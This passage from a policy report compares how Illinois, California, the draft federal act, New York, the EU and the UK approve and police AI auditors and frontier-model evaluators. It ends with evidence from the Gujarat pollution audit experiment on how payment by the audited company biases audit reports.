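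This is much closer to accreditation than anything in the Illinois act, because somebody other than the developer examines the auditor. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine how strict the examination is. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the audited companies will help shape the criteria for their auditors. Drawing the engineers from competing companies should make it harder for one company to dominate.

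According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a commission publish two sets of standards for assessing AI systems: a minimum based on California's legal requirements and an advanced set for safety well above that minimum. The enacted law has no commission and does not require the state to publish standards of either kind. The agency will identify existing standards and consider them when it writes its criteria. Two IVOs could therefore hold the same designation but measure developers against different standards.

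The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These have to take account of:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
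- lapses in cybersecurity

The list is reasonable, but the agency would need some way to find out about these problems, and SB 813 does not require it to inspect audits or accompany auditors on visits. Each IVO must report annually on its standards and methods, and on relevant changes to its governance policies and funding sources. It doesn't have to report how many faults it found, or how many it missed that later came to light. An IVO that overlooked a dangerous capability in good faith and documented its work neatly could keep its designation for years.

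#### Alignment and reuse under SB 813

Section 8898.1(g) of SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria and procedures "to the extent practicable" with existing professional and regulatory standards for audit and assurance. The agency could use this to accept accreditation under ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for bodies that verify claims, as evidence of an applicant's general competence. It could then concentrate on what an accreditor can't yet assess, such as the applicant's skill at finding dangerous capabilities.

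Under section 8898.1(h), which concerns duplication, the agency should, where practicable, accept reports, assessments and audits prepared to meet "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere, but only if they also satisfy the requirements of section 8898.1. This condition means that the similarity of the other requirements matters little, because a report that falls short of California's requirements in even one respect does not qualify. The provision may save an auditor from writing the same report twice, but it does not clearly allow the agency to accept a different kind of assurance as equally good. The agency could partly allow for this by writing criteria about what an auditor must be able to show and leaving the method open.

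It is also unclear what an audit of a developer would be reused for, because section 8898.1 covers how the agency sets up designation and does not require anyone to undergo an audit. An auditor would therefore most naturally use an old report in its own application, as evidence of the quality of its past work.

Under Section 8898.4, developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. The main incentive to do so is the effect an audit could have on a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* interprets this to mean that an audit can reduce a company's liability. It can, but the wording is neutral, and a report listing faults that the company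 then ignored would help the plaintiff. The provision also depends on which standard the audit followed and does not mention who performed it, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor that is not an IVO.

### California's register of AI auditors

Newsom approved Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering. Newsom's order brought the registry's deadline forward to 1 December 2027 but did not mention the ban on unregistered audits, so for 13 months auditors can register but don't have to.

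A covered AI audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. This excludes much of what evaluators do now. For example, a team that measures whether a model can help a novice culture a virus, without reference to any legal duty, is probably not conducting a covered audit and would not need to register. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer chose to have that framework audited, the audit would be covered. Other laws make audits compulsory. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits. The registry may therefore list many chatbot auditors before it lists many frontier model auditors.

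To register, an auditor submits its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. As in the bill's 2025 version, the agency does not have to judge whether the auditor's methods work.

The rules of conduct bar an auditor from taking on a covered audit if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic fits that wording far better than it fits the Illinois rule. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, and each team must collectively have the expertise the audit requires. An employee of the developer who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

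The enacted text drops the bill's earlier 12-month ban on auditors joining a company they had audited. An individual may not seek or accept a job at the company while taking part in its audit, but could start work there the week after their part in it ends.

AB 1405 requires each audit report to include a section on limitations, covering anything within scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Illinois has no such rule. The requirement is one of the most useful in either state because it makes it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. But its value to outsiders is limited, because the auditor gives the report to the company and the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

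The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint. Before removing an auditor from the registry, it must give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem. Because the act does not provide for routine inspections, enforcement depends on someone noticing a bad audit and reporting it. The auditor's employees are the most likely to notice, and the act protects them from retaliation.

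The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but they need not print the disclaimer beside it.

### Relying on the accountants' regulator

AB 1405 treats a licensed accountant or accounting firm as meeting its rules on independence, objectivity and integrity if the accountant or firm follows California's accountancy law, the professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and that institute's attestation standards. On similar terms, the act accepts an accountant's report in place of one with the prescribed contents, provided the report addresses the subjects the act requires. Accountants and accounting firms must still register and keep their records for ten years, like other auditors.

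If the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board had warned that the 2025 version of the bill could leave two regulators overseeing the same people, according to a California Legislature analysis. The enacted text gives the board authority over most of that overlap.

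In effect, the legislature has judged another profession's rules and oversight good enough, which is a finding of equivalence made by statute. There is a case for this because accountants have detailed independence rules and long experience of applying them, and losing a licence to practise would hurt a firm more than losing a place on a new registry. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors in general to work much as financial accounting firms do.

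The difficulty is that accountants meet the technical competence requirement through their profession's general duty of competence, whereas the act explicitly requires other auditors' teams to have the specialised expertise the audit calls for. If an accounting firm badly misjudged a test for dangerous biological capabilities, the case would go to a board whose experience is in accountancy. The agency may also adopt further professional standards for AI auditors, but accountants are deemed to satisfy the provision that covers those standards. On a plain reading, any new rule about AI expertise would therefore bind every registered auditor except the accountants.

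### What California may require next

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws. One idea was to embed IVOs at every large frontier developer. Another was to have developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified against standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". This would let auditors decide which standards were adequate for their own audits.

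The recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November give the state a larger role. Under the plan in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would write baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the expert panel would also have the state license IVOs, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

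These changes would turn a voluntary designation into something close to a permit, and would reverse the provision that no developer has to hire an IVO. They would also supply the common standards that the legislature removed from SB 813. None of this is law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Legislators would also have little to build on. In September, Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, was still calling for countries and AI companies to set up standards committees, partly so that evaluators could do their jobs properly, as reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

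### Washington and New York

The draft Great American AI Act would create IVOs at federal level. CAISI would license them, and the Department of Commerce would set minimum quality standards. CAISI is part of Commerce, so one department would both write the standards and decide who meets them. CAISI tests frontier models itself, so it should be better than a general licensing office at recognising a poor evaluator. But it would need to keep its testing separate from its licensing, or it would be judging organisations that do the same work as it does.

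A licence under this draft has no legal force yet. If Congress enacted the draft, Illinois could consider designating it under section 17, but only if it required large developers to undergo audits and report incidents, as well as licensing auditors. In California, section 8898.1(g) would encourage the agency to align its IVO criteria with the federal ones. Neither provision would matter if Congress overrode the state laws at the same time.

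The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is an even weaker basis for recognition. The companies that signed it promised to work with an "auditor or evaluator", so any of them could keep the promise by hiring someone to test one model's hacking ability. Each company chooses which one it hires, and the clause sets no test of competence. The accord is also voluntary, so it could not meet the Illinois condition on compulsory audits even if the agency treated it as federal guidance.

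New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) follows the approach of California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require an annual independent audit and has no procedure for approving auditors. A developer in New York can describe any outside assessments it has commissioned, but readers have to decide for themselves how much to trust those assessments.

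### The rules side by side

| Law or pledge | Who may audit | Who checks the auditor | Which outside audits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | The developer, when it hires; possibly a court later | Audits under a designated federal regime; none exists yet |
| California SB 813 | Any AI auditor may apply to become an IVO | Government Operations Agency | Reports made for substantially similar requirements, if they also satisfy section 8898.1 |
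| California AB 1405 | From 2029, only registered auditors, for covered audits | Government Operations Agency, after a complaint; Board of Accountancy for accountants | Accountants' reports under their own professional standards |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed IVOs | CAISI, under Commerce standards | Not settled |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Nobody named | No rule |
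| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | Nobody | No rule |

### One audit in two states

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has $3 billion in revenue and models above the Illinois computing threshold. It hires a nonprofit with 12 staff to carry out its 2028 audit for a fixed fee of $500,000. Over ten weeks, the nonprofit reads the developer's framework and unredacted reports, interviews 15 employees and repeats two biological tests. It finds that the developer substantially complied with section 10 but deviated from its framework once, by using a new model internally for six weeks before doing the risk review it had promised.

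Illinois doesn't approve auditors in advance, so the developer has to satisfy itself that the nonprofit is competent and that neither holds a financial interest in the other. The fixed fee is acceptable because it doesn't depend on the findings. If the nonprofit delivers its report on 2 June, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy by 2 July. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty over the late risk review, because a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a violation. If the Attorney General thought the audit was poor, they could again act only against the developer, for failing to obtain the audit the act requires.

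In California, the developer did not need an audit. The nonprofit's work might not be a covered audit, since "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law. But the developer would probably use the same framework to comply with SB 53, and might ask the nonprofit to report on its compliance with SB 53 too, which would make the audit covered. Whether the audit is covered has no consequences for the nonprofit in 2028, because registration is still optional.

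When the developer wants the same audit in February 2029, the nonprofit has to register before it can offer its services. One of its analysts ran the developer's risk reviews until she left eight months earlier. Illinois would let her work on the audit if the report disclosed the conflict, but California bars her from the team for another four months. The nonprofit must also add a section on limitations, which would say that it repeated no cybersecurity tests. An accounting firm doing the same job could follow its own profession's rules on both points.

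The nonprofit might also apply to become an IVO and submit its 2028 report as evidence of its work. The agency could accept the report under section 8898.1(h) if it met California's requirements, but having served its purpose in Illinois would not be enough. Designation would help the nonprofit win clients, but it would not require any developer to hire it.

If Congress had by then made audits compulsory and Illinois had designated the federal law, the developer could have declared that it would follow the federal rules instead. Illinois would then have checked only whether the developer had met the federal requirements, not whether the nonprofit was competent. The nonprofit's audit would have counted in Illinois if the federal rules accepted the nonprofit. If the federal government had refused it a licence, the nonprofit would have lost the work in Illinois as well.

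## How do the EU and the UK decide who may assess AI?

In the EU, public authorities approve the outside assessors for AI in sensitive uses, such as face recognition. But frontier developers pick the outside evaluators for their own general-purpose models and judge whether those evaluators are qualified. The UK government has no approval system for AI auditors and has chosen to build an auditing profession first.

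### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor?

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a use on the act's list, such as identifying people by their faces or choosing between job applicants, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must show that the system meets the act's requirements. Sometimes the provider needs a notified body to assess the system, the kind of organisation TÜV Rheinland was when it certified PIP's implants. *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the act, sets out who does the assessment.

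| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied them, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
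| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body.

Most listed uses therefore involve no outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documents, and declares that the software complies. The Commission can require outside assessment for these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

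In the EU, a provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessment until harmonised standards exist and it has applied them in full. After that, it may assess the system itself. Business groups in California argued the opposite, that a state should not require audits until standards exist. The EU's approach makes more sense, because an assessor's judgement is most useful when there is no agreed checklist. But it also means there will be fewer outside assessments once the standards are finished.

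In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment confirms that adding AI to a product doesn't in itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product's own law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still self-assess, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

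A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. A system that keeps learning after it is sold can change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes at the start.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be a legal entity established under the law of a member state. It must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, though they may use an assessed system that they need for their own operations. They also may not do anything, particularly consultancy, that could compromise their judgement.

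These rules are much stricter than those in Illinois, which forbid only financial interests between auditor and developer. A consulting firm that builds hiring software for its clients could audit a frontier developer in Illinois but could not become a notified body.

Article 31 is less exact about competence. It requires a notified body to have enough permanent staff with experience of the relevant AI systems, data and legal requirements, and to know enough to judge any work it gives to outsiders. The article doesn't specify how much experience is enough or how an applicant should prove it, so the authority that assesses the applicant has to decide.

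An organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. According to *Article 29*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the act, it must describe the activities and types of AI system for which it claims competence, and attach a certificate from a national accreditation body "where one exists". Without a certificate, it must supply other documents to prove that it meets Article 31.

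Accreditation is therefore optional, but it shortens the period for objections. After the national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, they have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it isn't. According to SpringLex, an online edition of EU law, if any of them objects, the Commission must consult the countries involved and the applicant, and then decide whether the authorisation is justified.

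The Omnibus added a list of codes that define the scope of each designation. One set covers regulated products and another covers biometric systems, with separate codes for remote identification, sorting people into categories and recognising emotions. A third set covers the underlying technology. Agentic AI falls under a code for emerging technologies. A body wanting to assess an emotion-recognition tool built on a general-purpose model would probably apply under both the emotion-recognition code and the code for generative AI. The technology codes should stop a body that understands older image-recognition software from assessing a generative system under the same approval.

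Organisations that are already notified bodies for products can assess the AI in those products if a national authority has already checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31, on independence, conflicts of interest, professional competence and internal expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, one application and one assessment can cover both designations.

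*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the procedure assigned to a system affects the requirements on the body that assesses it. This matters when comparing assessors, because two notified bodies can hold the same title after meeting different requirements.

Providers that need a notified body can normally choose any with the right designation. The Omnibus makes an exception for some systems under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. If OpenAI sold an emotion-recognition tool built on its own model and the tool needed outside assessment, the AI Office would be responsible for it. The Commission would entrust the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could end the arrangement immediately if the body did the job badly. OpenAI would still pay the body directly.

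### How a notified body loses its status

A national authority must investigate without delay if it has good reason to think that a body no longer meets Article 31 or is neglecting its duties, and it must hear the body's side. It then restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, the body then has ten days to tell the affected providers, and the authority has three months to report on how the failure affects the body's certificates. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

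After a full withdrawal, the remaining certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them and completes its own assessment within 12 months. Authorities can extend the certificates three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

This is fair to a provider who has done nothing wrong, but it depends on a second notified body having the right codes and enough time. If few such bodies exist, closing one could take lawful products off the market, and an authority that knows this will hesitate to close it. The EU had the same problem with organic food, where it kept extending old recognitions because traders had come to depend on them.

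A national authority might also want to protect a body based in its own country, so the act lets the European Commission step in. Under *Article 37*, the Commission investigates whenever there is reason to doubt a body's competence. It first asks the member state to act, and if the state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself. Illinois has no equivalent of either power.

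Both procedures begin only after someone has a doubt about a particular body. Neither article requires back-checks, in which a second inspector repeats some of the work to see what the first one missed.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons the European Parliament and Council gave were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements.

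The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them, so countries can designate assessors before providers have to use them. The extra time will help most if authorities spend it checking applicants' technical skill. If they leave designation until late 2027, they will be approving assessors in a hurry while providers wait for certificates.

### Article 39: assessors from outside the EU

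The act allows an assessment body established outside the EU to do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with its home country, according to the European Commission's *Article 39*. The body must also either meet the requirements of Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

The alternative is necessary because a foreign organisation can't meet Article 31(1), which requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state. A test of equivalence lets the EU accept a foreign body if it is as independent and competent as a European one. Article 39 doesn't specify who makes the comparison or what evidence they need, so each agreement would have to set out both.

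The act's explanatory preamble gives the reason for the rule in recital 127, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* reproduces. The recital refers to the EU's commitments under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade and calls for mutual recognition of results from competent bodies, wherever they are based.

No agreement appears to cover AI assessment yet. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but it covers only specific sectors, such as telecommunications equipment, electrical safety and medicines, and AI is not one of them. Adding AI could take a long time. The 1998 agreement included medicine factories, but the two sides did not agree to rely on each other's inspections of them until 2017.

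Without an agreement between the US and the EU, an American organisation that met every other requirement in Article 31 would still have to set up in the EU and apply there. Auditors in smaller countries face the same obstacle, and the EU may see less reason to negotiate with their governments.

The EU is more willing to accept equivalence between its own laws. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit how parts of the AI Act apply to a regulated product if the law covering that product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 and may not lower the overall level of protection. Comparing two texts written by EU legislators is far easier than judging a foreign assessor.

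### Evaluators of general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models themselves. The AI Act sets separate duties for the providers of these models, and the heaviest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must test such a model themselves and, under Appendix 3.5, have independent external evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

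An evaluator has to meet three conditions:

- It has substantial expertise in the risk concerned, and the technical skill and experience to evaluate models.
- It has adequate information security.
- It agrees to protect any confidential business information it needs to see.

The first condition applies to one risk at a time. SecureBio might qualify to evaluate whether AI helps with biological weapons, but not whether it helps with cyberattacks. Another organisation might qualify only for loss of control. This is more precise than Illinois's requirement of "demonstrated competence", which doesn't distinguish between fields.

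The developer, not an accreditor, decides whether an evaluator meets these conditions, and explains its choice in a report to the AI Office. The AI Office can question the choice, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who break the act's rules on general-purpose models. But the evaluator doesn't need anyone else's approval before it starts, and doing the work gives it no official status.

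A developer can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full risk assessment. The second is when it looked early for qualified evaluators (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) but couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

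The first exception makes sense for minor updates, because there are too few external evaluators to fully evaluate every small change. But the developer compares the two models itself, so a developer that overlooked a new danger would also skip the evaluation most likely to find it.

The second exception is easier to abuse. A developer could advertise for evaluators but offer little money, a short deadline or unattractive terms for publishing the results, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. To catch this, the AI Office would have to read the terms offered and ask evaluators why they did not apply. Accreditation could produce a public list of qualified evaluators, which would make the excuse harder to use.

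The code's legal effect is also limited. The Omnibus states that following a code of this kind does not create the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards give. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance after the Commission has assessed whether it is adequate. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way, and the code's conditions for evaluators don't bind it.

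The EU thus examines the assessor of a face-recognition system more closely than the evaluator of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. There are practical reasons for this difference, since product assessment is an established industry, while model evaluators are few and often American. A rule that only EU-based organisations could evaluate frontier models would have excluded METR and most of its peers. But the current approach leaves the EU relying on developers to judge their evaluators where a mistake could do the most harm.

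### The UK: build the profession first

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers a broader market, AI assurance, which includes audits, bias tests, risk assessments and similar services for companies that use or develop AI. The government counted more than 524 companies in this market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it, and the government found the quality of their services unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS.

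The government compared three ways to improve quality. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

| Option | What somebody would approve | Expected benefit | Why the government hesitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual auditor | Clients can see that staff have the right skills | Needs training and qualifications; the profession's boundaries are unclear |
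| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | More consistent services and easier access to foreign markets | Slow and costly; audits vary; good practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | An assurance firm | Confirmation that the firm is competent, impartial and consistent | Firms offer too many different services for one set of requirements |

It chose the first option for the near term and left the other two until the market is more mature. It was particularly worried that certifying methods now would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms did not take part because of the cost.

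Even the first option will come in stages. The government planned to bring together a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that set or check standards. In its first year, the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics, write a framework of the skills auditors need, and work out what information auditors need from clients. A certification or registration scheme would follow, possibly starting with AI auditing because it is one of the more developed parts of the market. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity workers.

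The case against early accreditation is weaker for frontier AI than for the market as a whole. It is hard to write one set of requirements for 524 companies that do different things, but a scheme for the few organisations that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities would be much narrower. An accreditor can limit its approval to a single activity.

Registering individuals also wouldn't help the insurer who can't tell a one-week audit from a three-month one. A code of ethics could help by forbidding auditors to draw conclusions their evidence doesn't support. But the roadmap gives auditors no right to the evidence they need. It acknowledges that companies often refuse to share information, and for now proposes only to map what information auditors need and write guidelines.

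Accreditation has nevertheless gone ahead for AI management systems, the one area with a suitable standard. In September 2025, UKAS was close to accrediting seven certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, including BSI and the American firm Schellman, and 12 more organisations were applying. UKAS was observing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India.

Progress on the profession is harder to measure. BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, describes professional bodies working together to define the skills and ethics that AI assurance needs. This matches the consortium's first tasks but is still some way from a register where clients could look up an auditor. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods aimed at the risks from highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026.

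### Could an American auditor work in Europe without a fresh assessment?

The San Francisco nonprofit that audited a developer under Illinois law might later become an independent verification organisation in California. Its American record would count differently under each of the three European systems.

For high-risk systems, neither state's recognition would count in the EU. Illinois doesn't approve auditors. California's designation would be an official decision, but no agreement under Article 39 gives it any effect in the EU. The nonprofit could set up a company in Ireland, for example, and apply to the Irish authority. It could submit its Californian file as evidence, but the authority would still have to check the nonprofit against Article 31. It could also work as a subcontractor to an existing notified body, which would have to make sure that the nonprofit met that article's requirements.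 That rule addresses the failure at Ali Enterprises, where an accredited certifier sent in an unaccredited firm.

For general-purpose models, the nonprofit could start as soon as a developer hired it. The developer, rather than a public authority, would have to make a fresh assessment of the nonprofit's expertise and security. A Californian designation would make the choice easier to defend to the AI Office, but it would not be enough on its own, because California might have designated the nonprofit for its work on cybersecurity when the European job concerned biological weapons.

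Its Illinois report would be of limited use for the same job, because the audit checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, while the code calls for tests of the model. The two biological tests the nonprofit repeated could help if they covered the right model. The interviews and document review would not replace an evaluation.

Under the UK's roadmap, the nonprofit could offer its services straight away without needing permission. Its American status would only be a selling point. If the UK creates a professional register, that status may not transfer easily, because California approves organisations while the UK plans to approve people. Each of the nonprofit's 12 staff might have to apply separately.

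## Does being paid by the audited company change what auditors report?

In most settings researchers have studied, auditors and raters report more favourably when the company they judge pays them. The effect is large in pollution audits in India, modest in factory inspections and bond ratings, and hard to find in some research on accountants. Much of this variation probably depends on how likely a false report is to be discovered. None of this research covers AI auditors, so applying it to them takes some inference.

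### Four routes from payment to bias

The most familiar way payment can influence an audit report is through the auditor's fear of losing the client. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that the organisations auditors examine hire and pay them, and can fire them. A fixed fee does not remove the fear, because the auditor can still lose next year's contract. Illinois and California ban contingent fees, which depend on the audit's result, but let developers decide whether to hire the same auditor again.

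An auditor may also hope to sell the client other services. An accounting firm might accept a small profit on an audit to win the client's consulting work, and the audit fee would then be a poor measure of how much money is at stake. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic raises this concern.

A company can also get a lenient report without pressuring anyone, by choosing an auditor who is already lenient. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of approving a weak safeguard. The chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that can find out their views in advance will probably get its approval, even if all five auditors are honest.

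An auditor who depends on a client may start to interpret doubtful evidence in the client's favour without noticing. Penalties for lying do little to prevent this, because the auditor believes the report is true.

US securities regulators distinguish independence in fact, meaning that the auditor is free of bias, from independence in appearance, meaning that the public sees the auditor as objective and unaffected by any financial interest in the client. An auditor can have one without the other, since an auditor paid by a developer may still judge it fairly, and one who takes no money from the developer may be too friendly with its staff to do so. Regulators can check contracts but can't observe bias directly, so in practice they mostly check independence in appearance. Researchers studying independence in fact have to compare auditors' reports with something else, such as a second measurement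 or the reports of an auditor the client doesn't pay.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues redesigned pollution audits with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission an audit every year. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, for about a day each time, and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

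But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

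1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

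The researchers scored accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's reading for each pollutant and dividing it by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks would score zero.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

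Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, a range that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

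The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. It also narrowed the average gap between reported and measured pollution by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining. That comparison uses only the auditors' reports. When Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports with the back-checks, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

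About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when it had reason to expect a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

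### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Auditors under the new system no longer depended on the plant for work, earned nearly twice the usual fee and faced back-checks. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and continued to invent readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of taking measurements.

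Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, but there was no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus therefore probably had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at the same time, so they could not test it by random assignment.

At plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately, even though the plants still paid them. This is tentative evidence that checking auditors' work can help even when the payer stays the same.

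The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors falsify reports when clients choose them and pay them too little for the work, and nobody checks the reports. It is much weaker evidence that paying auditors from a central pool would have been enough to stop this.

### Factory inspections and bond ratings

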